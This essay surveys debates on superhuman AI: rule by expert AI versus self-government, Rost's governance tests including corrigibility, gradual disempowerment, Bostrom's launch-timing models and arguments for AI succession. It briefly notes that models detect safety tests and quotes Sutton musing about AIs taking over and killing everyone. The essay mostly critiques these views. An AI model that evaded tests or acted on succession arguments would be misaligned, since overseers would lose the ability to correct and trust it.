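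Other mathematicians are more cheerful. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 of them at a congress in Philadelphia in July. Many were optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future. Some thought AI might eventually surpass people at every mathematical task, but said this would not change people's reasons for wanting to do mathematics. However, the group included prominent professors with secure jobs, and the interviews predated the autumn's AI proofs.

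Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still play and follow tournaments. But chess is a contest between people, and the existence of a stronger machine doesn't spoil it. A mathematician who wants to discover something new is more like the Culture's aid workers, because a machine may discover it first. People who love the activity itself will probably lose less than those who need the result to depend on them.

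Limiting AI to human-level ability would protect only some of what people would lose to a superhuman AI. Most people are not experts, and an AI that matched the best doctors would leave an average doctor with almost as little to do as a superhuman AI would.

### What would make it boss?

The case for letting the wisest rule is much older than AI. Plato compared democracy to a ship on which the sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned navigation. The economist Bryan Caplan defended a modern version in a debate with the philosopher David Estlund. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan says that "because I know best" seems a much better reason for giving orders than "because there are more of us". Majorities also boss people around, and if it is arrogant to give orders because you know better, it must be even more arrogant to do so when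 you don't. In Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006), Caplan argues that a panel of economists that blocked a tariff would be stopping the majority from bossing consumers.

This argument is stronger for a well-meaning superhuman AI than for economists, who disagree with one another and have interests of their own. If the AI's policies would save a million lives a year, insisting on self-government would mean a million more deaths a year.

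In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what to do, but he denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls the mistake the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian may know what you should eat, but you don't wrong her by eating cake. In the debate with Caplan, Estlund says that expertise can justify political authority only if all reasonable citizens, though not necessarily everyone, could accept the claim to expertise. Some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best, according to Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), so economists can't rule on that basis. Caplan thinks this test comes close to assuming that democracy is right.

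A superhuman AI might pass Estlund's test in some areas. No reasonable person doubts that computers play better chess than people, and an AI's economic forecasts might one day be just as hard to dispute. But citizens who agreed on every forecast about a tariff could still reasonably disagree about whether cheaper shoes are worth a closed factory.

People might also disagree about which AI to believe. Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that citizens of a diverse society normally either have no good reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no single expert has authority over everybody. If several companies offered superhuman advisers, people would probably trust the one that shared their outlook.

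The political scientist Robert Dahl made a more practical objection to rule by the wise, which he called guardianship. Guardians would need exceptional knowledge and virtue, and Dahl argued that no identifiable group had ever shown enough of either. An AI that is superhuman and means well has both by assumption. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) observes that the case against guardianship would then have to rest on deeper reasons, such as the value of governing yourself even if you do it worse.

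The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority is more favorable to rule by AI. On his service conception, an authority is legitimate if following its instructions helps people act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgment would. You have good reason not to poison yourself, so you should follow a pharmacist's instructions about the dose, even if you don't understand the chemistry. Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well. A wise AI might therefore have authority over drug safety but not over whom you marry. Rost adds that people must be able to judge the authority's record for themselves, which could be difficult if the AI influences the statistics they would use.

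Philip Pettit's theory of freedom is the least favorable to rule by a well-meaning AI. Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in your life, even power they never use. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still a slave, because everything he enjoys depends on the master's goodwill. A kind superhuman ruler would be the same sort of master unless people could effectively challenge its decisions. This objection is serious if people can only hope that the AI will stay kind. It is weaker if the AI's design prevents it from interfering at will, though people would need a way to check that the design worked.

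### Rost's six tests

Rost, who heads an organization that studies how people might govern far more capable AI, combines these theories into six tests. He applies them to a modest form of superhuman rule. The AI has binding authority over one defined area, such as checking whether countries obey a treaty, and national and local governments keep the rest. People can suspend or dissolve it, and must renew its mandate from time to time. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do the job it was given. He tries each test first on an existing institution:

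| Test | What it asks | Existing example | Result for superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens understand and accept the reasons for its decisions? | A sentencing algorithm in Wisconsin | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can people inspect it, question it and impose penalties? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |
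| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't do the job? | National parliaments' power to object to proposed EU laws | Fails, but better institutions might repair it |
| Resilience | Can everything else keep working if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better institutions might repair it |

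The legitimacy test depends on a distinction between secret reasoning and reasoning that people can't follow. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, although its developer kept the workings secret. The court required warnings about the secrecy and allowed the program to inform a sentence but not determine it. Disclosure would have solved the secrecy problem, but it would not help if people couldn't understand an AI's reasoning. Rost expects this to be the normal case, because an AI restricted to reasoning that people can follow would lose its advantage.

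Rost overstates the problem. A plan may take superhuman ability to find and still be easy to explain, as a brilliant chess move often is once someone has played it. But understanding may not be enough for every theory of legitimacy. Kolt notes that some theories trace the legitimacy of legal institutions to their human origins, and a law written by an AI would lack such origins even if it were perfectly clear.

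People would lose non-domination for a different reason. When a human institution dominates people, they can narrow its mandate or replace its officials, but these reforms don't help if the domination comes from the gap in ability between the AI and people.

Under subsidiarity, it would be hard to keep the AI to its mandate, which could expand in three ways. An AI responsible only for preventing pandemics might do so well that parliaments ask it to run the hospitals too. In the next outbreak, it might close borders without permission, and parliaments might approve the decision once the outbreak has ended. And because epidemics depend on travel, farming and housing, nobody could say exactly where its responsibilities end. Rost suggests that clear boundaries and independent reviewers could help. But the reviewers would have to block expansions that would probably do good, and might not stay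 popular for long.

Rost suggests using several AIs with different objectives that check one another, so that a single failure would not disable everything. Copies of one model would not be independent enough for this.

In Rost's analysis, the checks on existing institutions work separately. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and refuse to reappoint that person. With a superhuman AI, people must be able to judge for themselves how well it is doing before they can accept its reasons, evaluate its record or contest its decisions. If they lose that ability, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all weaken at once.

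The tests may be biased against AI, since they come from theories about people governing people. Rost replies that the tests don't simply fail everything, since existing institutions get mixed results on them. This shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but it would not persuade someone like Caplan, who judges a government mainly by its outcomes and might reject some of the tests. Rost also requires a proposal to pass all six tests, while admitting that real institutions don't pass them perfectly. A superhuman AI could fail several and still govern better than the politicians it replaced.

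Rost answers that judging by results also requires independent judgment. Hospital waiting times and other official figures can improve for the wrong reasons, and an AI far more capable than its overseers may be the only one able to tell whether a figure still measures what people care about. This is a good reason to distrust a superhuman ruler's statistics. But people would notice without statistics if their children stopped dying, and the argument doesn't show that they would be wrong to accept such a ruler in that case.

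### Are central banks and courts fair comparisons?

Central banks and courts are fair comparisons for an AI with one narrow job. Few voters can follow the mathematics of monetary policy, but they can see what happens to prices, and their representatives can change the bank's mandate. An AI that set interest rates would be in much the same position, even if it did so far better than any economist. A judge may write a 200-page opinion, but a patient reader can follow it and a higher court can overturn it. An AI that decided tax disputes and published its reasons could work similarly.

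The comparison gets weaker as the AI's role expands. If the same AI set interest rates, advised the legislators who supervised the central bank and wrote most of the news that voters read, nobody would have an independent way to judge it. Human officials also live among the people they govern, pay the same prices, worry about their reputations and eventually retire. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator in an emergency, and he resigned after sixteen days. Rost attributes the success of the Roman dictatorship partly to social pressure and partly to the dictator's limited advantage over everyone else. Even with such pressure, governments have often kept emergency powers long after the emergency ended.

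A human-level limit would therefore do more for self-government than for meaning in people's lives. These checks depend on AIs and people being roughly equal in ability, and the limit would preserve that equality as long as there were not too many AIs for people to keep track of.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose their say without ever deciding to give it up. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that small improvements in AI could have this effect even if no AI tries to seize power. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without people. A company pays wages because it needs workers, and a government that mistreats too many citizens may run short of taxpayers, soldiers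 and clerks. AI that can do the same work removes the need for people and weakens their ability to steer these systems.

In the economy, AI takes over jobs and then management decisions, because human managers are slower. People then earn a smaller share of total income, so they have less influence as customers. In culture, AI produces more of the stories, songs, arguments and companionship. Ideas that left whole communities unable to support themselves have tended to die out with their followers, but AI could keep producing and spreading such ideas. The state comes to rely on AI to collect taxes, draft laws and keep order. If it gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines, it needs its citizens' cooperation less and may become efficient without being democratic.

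Each change makes the others worse. Money buys political influence, laws decide who can own what, and culture affects what people ask of the economy and government. Meanwhile, every manager or minister who hands a task to AI may get a better result. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of power shrinks although they may live better, from absolute disempowerment, in which they become worse off and may struggle to meet basic needs. If the economy grew a hundredfold while people's share of it fell from 100% to 5%, they would be five times as rich. They might be very happy with this, unless whoever controlled the other 95% began outbidding them for land and energy.

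People could start to lose control of their affairs while they still appear to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will first face competition from teams of people and AI assistants. A newspaper editor might let an AI choose the stories because its choices get more clicks, and end up with a paper that no longer reflects what she thinks is important. If her paper drives more careful rivals out of business, human judgment will have less influence on the news, even though people still edit the papers.

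### Would property, votes and resistance protect people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would probably keep their economic power even if they stopped earning wages, because they would still own companies, land and computers, and AI could invest the income for them. If AIs earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50%. People would also remain the customers for most culture and could choose what was good for them. The paper predicts great inequality, because many people own very little, but not that everyone would lose power.

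*Also very rough response*, a discussion in which Kulveit and a co-author reply, counters that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Workers who lose their savings can still earn, but in an automated economy everyone would be in the position of pensioners, who may go hungry if they lose their pensions. Formal rights can also outlast real power. British tax officials have collected revenue in the king's name since about the thirteenth century, but the king no longer decides how to spend it.

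Another participant objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave way with those examples in mind. On this reading, the history of monarchy looks more like an ordinary takeover. The correction to the analogy is fair but not very comforting, because it suggests that people who depend on formal rights may keep them only until someone strong enough objects.

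Trade might protect people if AI always had some use for their work. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued this from comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Another reader replied with an example. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. If both already exist, the human can usefully make a widget. But if the resources that support the human could support a second Mind, two Minds would make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, while one Mind and one human would make only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion more formally, finding that an AI's gains from trading with humans fall to zero as its dependence on them ends. A well-meaning AI would support people anyway, but they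 would then be relying on its kindness, a situation Pettit calls domination.

The main dispute is over what counts as an aligned AI. The critic thinks that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend either on misaligned AI or on a few people gaining most of the power. In the critic's view, if the heads of governments and AI companies had honest superhuman advisers, they would see the danger coming and would be few enough to agree on a way to stop it. The critic guesses that every human losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

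Kulveit's side asks whom the AIs in a government would be aligned to. If they served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever the AIs proposed. If they served the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship. The critic asks why officials in the first case would not notice the problem and change the AIs' goals. They might, at least while they still understood what they were signing. But even if a few dozen officials and executives kept power, most people would be little better off than if everyone had lost it.

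Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader objection to gradual scenarios, in which society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible because people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. They form movements, pass laws and refuse to use things, and Jedlička thinks a slow process gives them time to understand the problem and respond. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that people will still be able to vote, regulate AI and redistribute income.

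Resistance probably makes the worst outcomes less likely, but it works better early, when people will have the most bargaining power but won't yet see how much they stand to lose. A general strike can bring down a government only if the government hasn't already replaced its workers.

The critic's most radical suggestion is that handing decisions to an aligned AI might be good. People are often selfish and incompetent, and letting them make the big decisions may come to seem like letting a ten-year-old make them. Chin and colleagues leave some room for this view, since they think humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. But parents who decide for a ten-year-old expect to stop when the child grows up. An AI would be like such a parent if it helped people judge its decisions and take back the power to make them if they chose. Without that help,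 people would stay dependent on the AI permanently.

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI never exceeds human ability. An employer replaces a worker when a machine does the job about as well for less money, so if millions of AIs worked at the level of a human expert, the economy, and eventually the state, could stop depending on citizens. A human-level limit would do little to prevent this unless governments also restricted the number of copies or reserved some jobs and decisions for people.

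## What would living people gain from AI that exceeds them?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease or old age. If a superhuman AI could cure disease and stop ageing, a limit that delayed it by one year might lead to up to 62 million deaths that it could have prevented. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that, because of such deaths, people now alive would have a higher life expectancy if someone built superintelligence fairly soon, even at a considerable risk that it would kill everyone.

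Bostrom expects the gains to be mostly medical. A superintelligence that shared human goals might regrow the neurons a patient has lost to Alzheimer's disease, or destroy every cell of a tumour without the side effects of chemotherapy. It could also make the world much richer, which would matter most to people who are poor now. It could help governments avoid wars and counter engineered diseases, which might otherwise kill people before they grew old.

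Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without the operation, the patient's daily risk of dying is small but adds up, and death will probably come within months. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds it will add many years of better health. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which other writers have used, because a roulette player starts out healthy. Unlike humanity, though, the patient can refuse the operation and risks only one life.

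In his calculations, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, judging an act by its effects on particular people, in this case those alive now. He leaves future generations for later work, although he argued in earlier papers that they were the main reason to avoid extinction.

### The simplest model

Suppose people have L₀ years left to live on average without superintelligence and L₁ years with it, and that launching it carries a probability p of killing everyone immediately. Launching gives them (1 − p) × L₁ years on average, which is more than L₀ if:

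p < 1 − L₀/L₁

For L₀, Bostrom takes the world's life expectancy at birth, about 73 years, subtracts the median age, a little over 30, and rounds the result to 40. For L₁, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, between 0.05% and 0.08%. At 0.07% a year, people would live another 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. The threshold is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

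The model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows only that average life expectancy would rise even with a 97% risk of extinction, not that such a risk is acceptable. When a reader took it that way in the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that calling the risk acceptable could be "highly misleading" because the model leaves out too much. The paper encourages this misreading by listing the 97% figure in a table headed "Acceptable AI-risk", but it also states that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

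The threshold depends heavily on the assumed gain in lifespan. Bostrom told another reader that he had picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate the point. He also gives the threshold for a gain of only 20 years, and the same formula gives the others here:

| What superintelligence achieves | Average years left | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing stops for everyone | 1,400 | 97% |
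| Ageing stops, but a 0.1% yearly risk of some other disaster killing everyone remains | 583 | 93% |
| Ageing stops for one person in ten | 176 | 77% |
| Everyone gains 20 years | 60 | 33% |
| Everyone gains five years | 45 | 11% |
| Ageing stops for 3,000 billionaires | 40.0005 | 0.001% |

A reader suggested billionaires as a warning about unequal access. If only they got the treatment, the world's average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. It is more worrying if one person in ten gets it, because the average gain still seems to justify a 77% risk of death, even though the other nine would be risking their lives for nothing.

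Some philosophers doubt that the gains would come in time to help people alive today. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) concludes that there isn't enough reason to think a superintelligence able to solve humanity's major problems is close. AI's progress in mathematics since then has given us less reason to doubt its abilities. But a computer can check a proof in hours, while a drug against ageing would need years of trials, and Bostrom expects clinical trials to delay the benefits of AI that falls just short of superintelligence.

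The model also assumes that death is the worst possible outcome. One reader objected that an AI that obeyed only a few powerful people might let them keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of a life as bad as the successful outcome is good, the threshold would fall to about 49%.

### Would another year's delay pay?

Developers can also launch later, when the AI may be safer. Suppose 8 billion people are alive, the risk is 20% today, and a year of safety research would reduce it by a tenth, to 18%. If developers launch now, an expected 6.4 billion people (80%) live to enjoy the benefits. If they wait a year, 200 million people die in the meantime, because in Bostrom's model an average of 40 remaining years means that one person in 40 dies each year. The other 7.8 billion then have an 82% chance, so the delay leaves the expected number almost unchanged, at about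 6.4 billion.

The actual death rate is much lower, however. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die in a year, which is 0.8% of the population and less than a third of the model's figure. The model overstates the early deaths because it gives everyone the same risk every year, whereas most people now alive are young enough to have a low risk for decades. The difference matters most when the initial risk is moderate:

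| Risk now | Risk in a year | Expected survivors if launched now | If launched in a year, at the model's death rate | If launched in a year, at the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 7.60 billion | 7.45 billion | 7.58 billion |
| 20% | 18% | 6.40 billion | 6.40 billion | 6.51 billion |
| 50% | 45% | 4.00 billion | 4.29 billion | 4.37 billion |

Extending the comparison to every possible launch date gives a simple rule. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

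p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

With Bostrom's death rates and a risk that falls by 10% a year (r ≈ 0.105), p* is about 19%. His model therefore recommends these delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
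| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays make sense when the initial risk is high and safety research makes moderate progress. If research makes AI safer very quickly, people don't need to wait long, and if it achieves almost nothing, more people die during the wait than the wait saves.

These delays become longer at the actual death rate. If risk falls 10% a year, p* drops from 19% to about 6%, and the best delay for an initial risk of 20% grows from eight months to around a decade. The general argument still holds, because past some point more people die from waiting than are saved by it. But someone who cares only about living people has less reason to hurry than it first seemed.

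### When later years count for less

Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them on the spot. A model that counts every extra year equally rates the bet as highly as refusing it, so Bostrom adds more realistic preferences. One is a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes a year of life a century from now worth only about 5% as much as a year now. He also assumes that each extra year adds less value than the one before. In his main version, the value of a life rises with its length to the power 0.74, so a life twice as long is worth only 1.67 times as much. A 50% chance of 1.67 is worth about 0.84, less than the 1 a person already has, so someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss.

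He also supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, which makes people more willing to take the risk. Adding these assumptions one at a time to the choice between launching now and never launching gives:

| Assumptions | Threshold |
|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% |
| Later years count for 3% less each year | 44% |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | 72% |
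| Extra life also has diminishing value | 61% |

Even for someone who cares only about their own life, a modest preference for the near future cuts the 97% figure by more than half. The thresholds are still far above any risk a regulator would accept from a power station or a new drug. If developers can wait, and the risk falls by 10% a year, the recommended delay in the version that combines all these assumptions is about one year from an initial risk of 20% and eight years from 50%. In both cases, developers would launch with roughly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

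### What about the worst-off?

A seventy-year-old with cancer can't wait twenty years for a safer AI the way a healthy thirty-year-old in a rich country can. People who are poor or in constant pain also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, so Bostrom concludes that a prioritarian government should launch sooner than one that counts everyone equally. People in poor countries are younger on average than people in rich countries, but they still have fewer years left on average.

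The conclusion would change if a person who reaches about seventy has already had a full life. The young would then be worse off than the old because they might never reach seventy, and a risky launch would threaten them most. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks old age seems less valuable mainly when it brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

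The study shows that very old people value their lives highly, but not that they would risk everyone else's lives to extend their own. The prioritarian argument also assumes that the worst-off would get the treatment. If it went first to people who could pay, the poor would take the same risk as everyone else and might die before getting it.

### Fast to the capability, then a short pause

Developers may learn more about the safety of a finished AI in a few months than they could in years of studying weaker ones. They can test the real system, watch how it behaves as they gradually give it more power, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore separates the time until superhuman AI becomes possible from any pause between then and full deployment. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months of the pause, 25% a year for the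 next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

In Bostrom's model, if the capability existed today and the slower of the two rates applied, the best pause would be about four months for an initial risk of 5% and 1.3 years for 20% or 50%. A pause of 1.3 years would cut a 20% risk to about 10%, and a 50% risk to 26%. Waiting longer would save too few people to make up for the deaths during the wait. In several scenarios where the capability is still years away, reaching it sooner is better, because safety research is more productive once the capability exists.

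One reader compared this plan to speeding towards a cliff and braking at the last moment. The plan works only if somebody can pause in time, and Bostrom admits that a leading developer may be just a few months ahead of its competitors. He most favors a pause in which the leader uses up its lead on extra precautions, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. In a close race, it might end before the most useful work is finished.

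He worries more about government-imposed pauses. They might drive research into secret military projects, or last so long that much better chips and algorithms make the next advance dangerously sudden. They might also become permanent if the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting.

The plan's most important assumption is rapid early progress, and there is little evidence for it. Bostrom also models safety tests that an AI fails with a probability equal to the risk it poses. Real tests are less informative when a model detects that it is being tested, as recent models increasingly do. If developers learned little from studying the finished system, there would be less reason to hurry towards it, and they would have built something dangerous without knowing how to make it safe.

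Waiting for superintelligence would also mean fewer deaths if medicine improved without it. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, due within five years, that would slow age-related decline by 90%. Fewer lives would then be lost in a fifty-year wait than in a ten-year wait today. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, which one reader considered the paper's biggest omission. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, claims that AI which remains a human tool could provide all the benefits without the risks.

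### Children and later generations

Bostrom's models count only the years that living people lose, so they treat everyone now alive dying of old age and a superintelligence killing everyone as the same except for timing. This leaves out the children and grandchildren who would carry on in the first case but not in the second.

Even people who never think about the distant future usually want their children to outlive them. Bostrom expects this wish to make little difference overall, because grandparents might accept a delay in advanced AI for their grandchildren's sake, while the young might want to hurry it for their grandparents' sake. This is plausible for love between relatives. But Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected in the online discussion that people also want the world not to end, and no opposite wish cancels that one out. Bostrom agreed that people have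 such preferences and said they belong in a separate analysis of how to minimize extinction risk.

It is unclear how much people care about later generations. One participant pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not consider extinction uniquely bad. Another replied that governments plan for nuclear waste to stay buried for hundreds of years. But even moderate concern would change the model's results. A reader reworked the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. These people would still expect to live another 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6%.

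The same reader offered a more troubling comparison, with a superintelligence that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would be the same as with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, and the survivors could at least have descendants. Yet almost everybody would call the first plan mass murder. Bostrom replied that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the consequences are equal, and that some people would object to such an unequal outcome. His first point is more convincing as a defense of a government that fails to stop an AI company than of the company, which would be choosing to launch.

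### Who may accept the risk?

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who says Bostrom has greatly influenced his thinking about AI, was dismayed by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction to living people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom present reckless conclusions and then say they merely follow from a view he was exploring. This is partly unfair, since philosophers often work out what a theory implies without endorsing it, and Bostrom has said that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is the correct one. But the paper's slogan and its comparison with surgery don't mention the restriction to living people, and a policymaker could easily quote them alone.

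Häggström also thinks the models misdescribe what living people want. He doubts that many ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for a chance to live to a thousand. He considers it unacceptably paternalistic to risk their lives on the grounds that they are confused about their own interests.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) objects most strongly that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers first. On Bostrom's view, the passengers are more like patients on the way to an emergency operation. They might reasonably say yes, but the driver would still have to ask.

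Häggström accepts that giving each person a veto would amount to a ban, because somebody would always refuse. He asks instead that a solid majority of the world's population agree, after elections in which voters were well informed and AI risk was a central issue. A majority could also vote to wait, and the dying would then lose their chance without having agreed to it. Neither choice can have everyone's consent, but a mistaken decision to wait, unlike extinction, can be reversed for those still alive.

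Even a low limit on risk can fail if developers apply it to one product at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in return for advanced AI, partly because it might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns that if each new model from each company carried a 2% risk, the total risk would soon become enormous; after 35 releases, extinction would be more likely than not.

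### Wanting superintelligence, but later

People who want to stop AI development now often share Bostrom's long-term hopes for superintelligence. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, thinks humanity shouldn't give up on superintelligence for ever, because a future without it would fall far short of what it could have been. He hopes for a strange and varied civilization whose values have improved on today's. But he considers it reckless to try building superintelligence now, because he expects that anything like present methods would end in catastrophe.

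The book calls for an indefinite worldwide ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that its authors still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and that they suggest having genetically engineered geniuses help humanity build it safely.

Under Bostrom's own model, someone as pessimistic as Soares should wait. If the initial risk is 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay is about 35 years, even for people who care only about their own life expectancy. If research makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch. But someone who puts the initial risk at 5% and expects the same yearly progress should launch immediately.

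## Would it matter if AI took humanity's place?

Bostrom bases his case for building superintelligence soon on what it would do for people alive today. Others see AI as humanity's heir, so they would accept superhuman agents even if people gained nothing from them. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms. Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses this quarrel in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) and says he could take either side, depending on what the AIs were like.

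AI succession means that AIs replace people in deciding what happens in the world. People might live on in a minor role or die out. Supporters may claim that succession is inevitable, that it is morally permissible or that it is good. These claims need separate arguments, because succession could be inevitable and still be terrible, or it could lead to a better world and still be wrong if getting there meant killing people.

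### Is succession inevitable?

The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized the idea of AIs as offspring in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected machines to inherit human culture and develop it further without human biology. They would work for people at first, then go their own way like grown children while humanity faded away. This didn't distress Moravec, partly because he thought competition would push human and machine minds towards the same efficient forms, so distinctively human minds would soon disappear anyway.

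Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI by trial and error with rewards), gave a more explicit argument in an interview with Patel:

1. No government or organization speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
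4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

The first step is too weak to support the conclusion. Countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without a world government or a shared philosophy. AI may be much harder to restrict than those chemicals, but people can agree to restrict one technology while disagreeing about almost everything else. The third step assumes that any attempt at a limit will fail, so it can't be a reason to believe that.

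The fourth step is more plausible, though intelligence doesn't automatically bring power. One reader of Carlsmith's essays on AI, discussed below, pointed out that smart people don't act as one side against everyone else, and AIs might be just as divided. This is a good objection to stories of a sudden united takeover, but Sutton's argument requires only the gradual shift of wealth and influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

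Even if all four steps are right, they don't favour separate agents over enhanced humans, because Sutton says the successors could be either. Patel accepted the whole argument and still wanted to know what kind of succession it would be. A Russian in the 1900s who thought the tsar was ruining the country had good reason to want change, but should have asked what kind of change before joining the Bolsheviks. Patel compared shaping AI to raising children. Parents shouldn't decide that their son will be president, but they can teach him to be honest and to refuse harmful requests.

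Sutton thinks people should be proud to be succeeded by AI. He describes plants, animals and people as replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. He thinks AI begins an age of design, in which intelligent beings understand intelligence and can deliberately change it, and he ranks this with the appearance of stars, planets and life. Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, urged people to embrace the change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

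Today's AIs don't fit this account well. An AI is more like a child than a bridge in that its developers train it on data and understand little of what happens inside it. A transition also isn't good just because it is large, since even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs began a new stage in the history of life.

Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier remark in which he asked his audience to consider whether it would be so bad if AIs refused to cooperate, took over and killed everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the remark in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book.

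### Would AIs be our descendants?

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues for accepting even very strange AIs because they will literally be our descendants. He defines your "genes" as whatever parts of you determine how you and your descendants behave, and says that most of those have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs human tendencies such as friendship, laughter and respect for law so that they can work among people, and these AIs will pass the tendencies on to the AIs they build. Natural selection favours creatures that support their descendants, even very different ones, so Hanson regards the urge to fight AI as an evolutionary mistake.

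But natural selection is a poor moral guide. By the same standard, contraception is a mistake too.

Hanson compares restricting AI to forbidding anyone to leave Earth for fear that the settlers will outnumber the people who stayed behind and perhaps kill them. He says that before there are any settlers, nobody has a general evolutionary reason to favour one kind of descendant over another. He makes an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be worse suited to space than other people's. Parents whose children will have to compete with faster and cheaper minds are in much the same position.

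Hanson also thinks that human descendants would not share today's values even if nobody built AI. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, he argues that people are culturally very flexible, that cultures have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and that both will probably speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, 20 years would bring a thousand years of cultural change. People alive today could come into conflict with younger, more powerful humans whose values they found alien. Hanson asks why it should matter so much whether such descendants come from "metal and math" or from sex and parenting.

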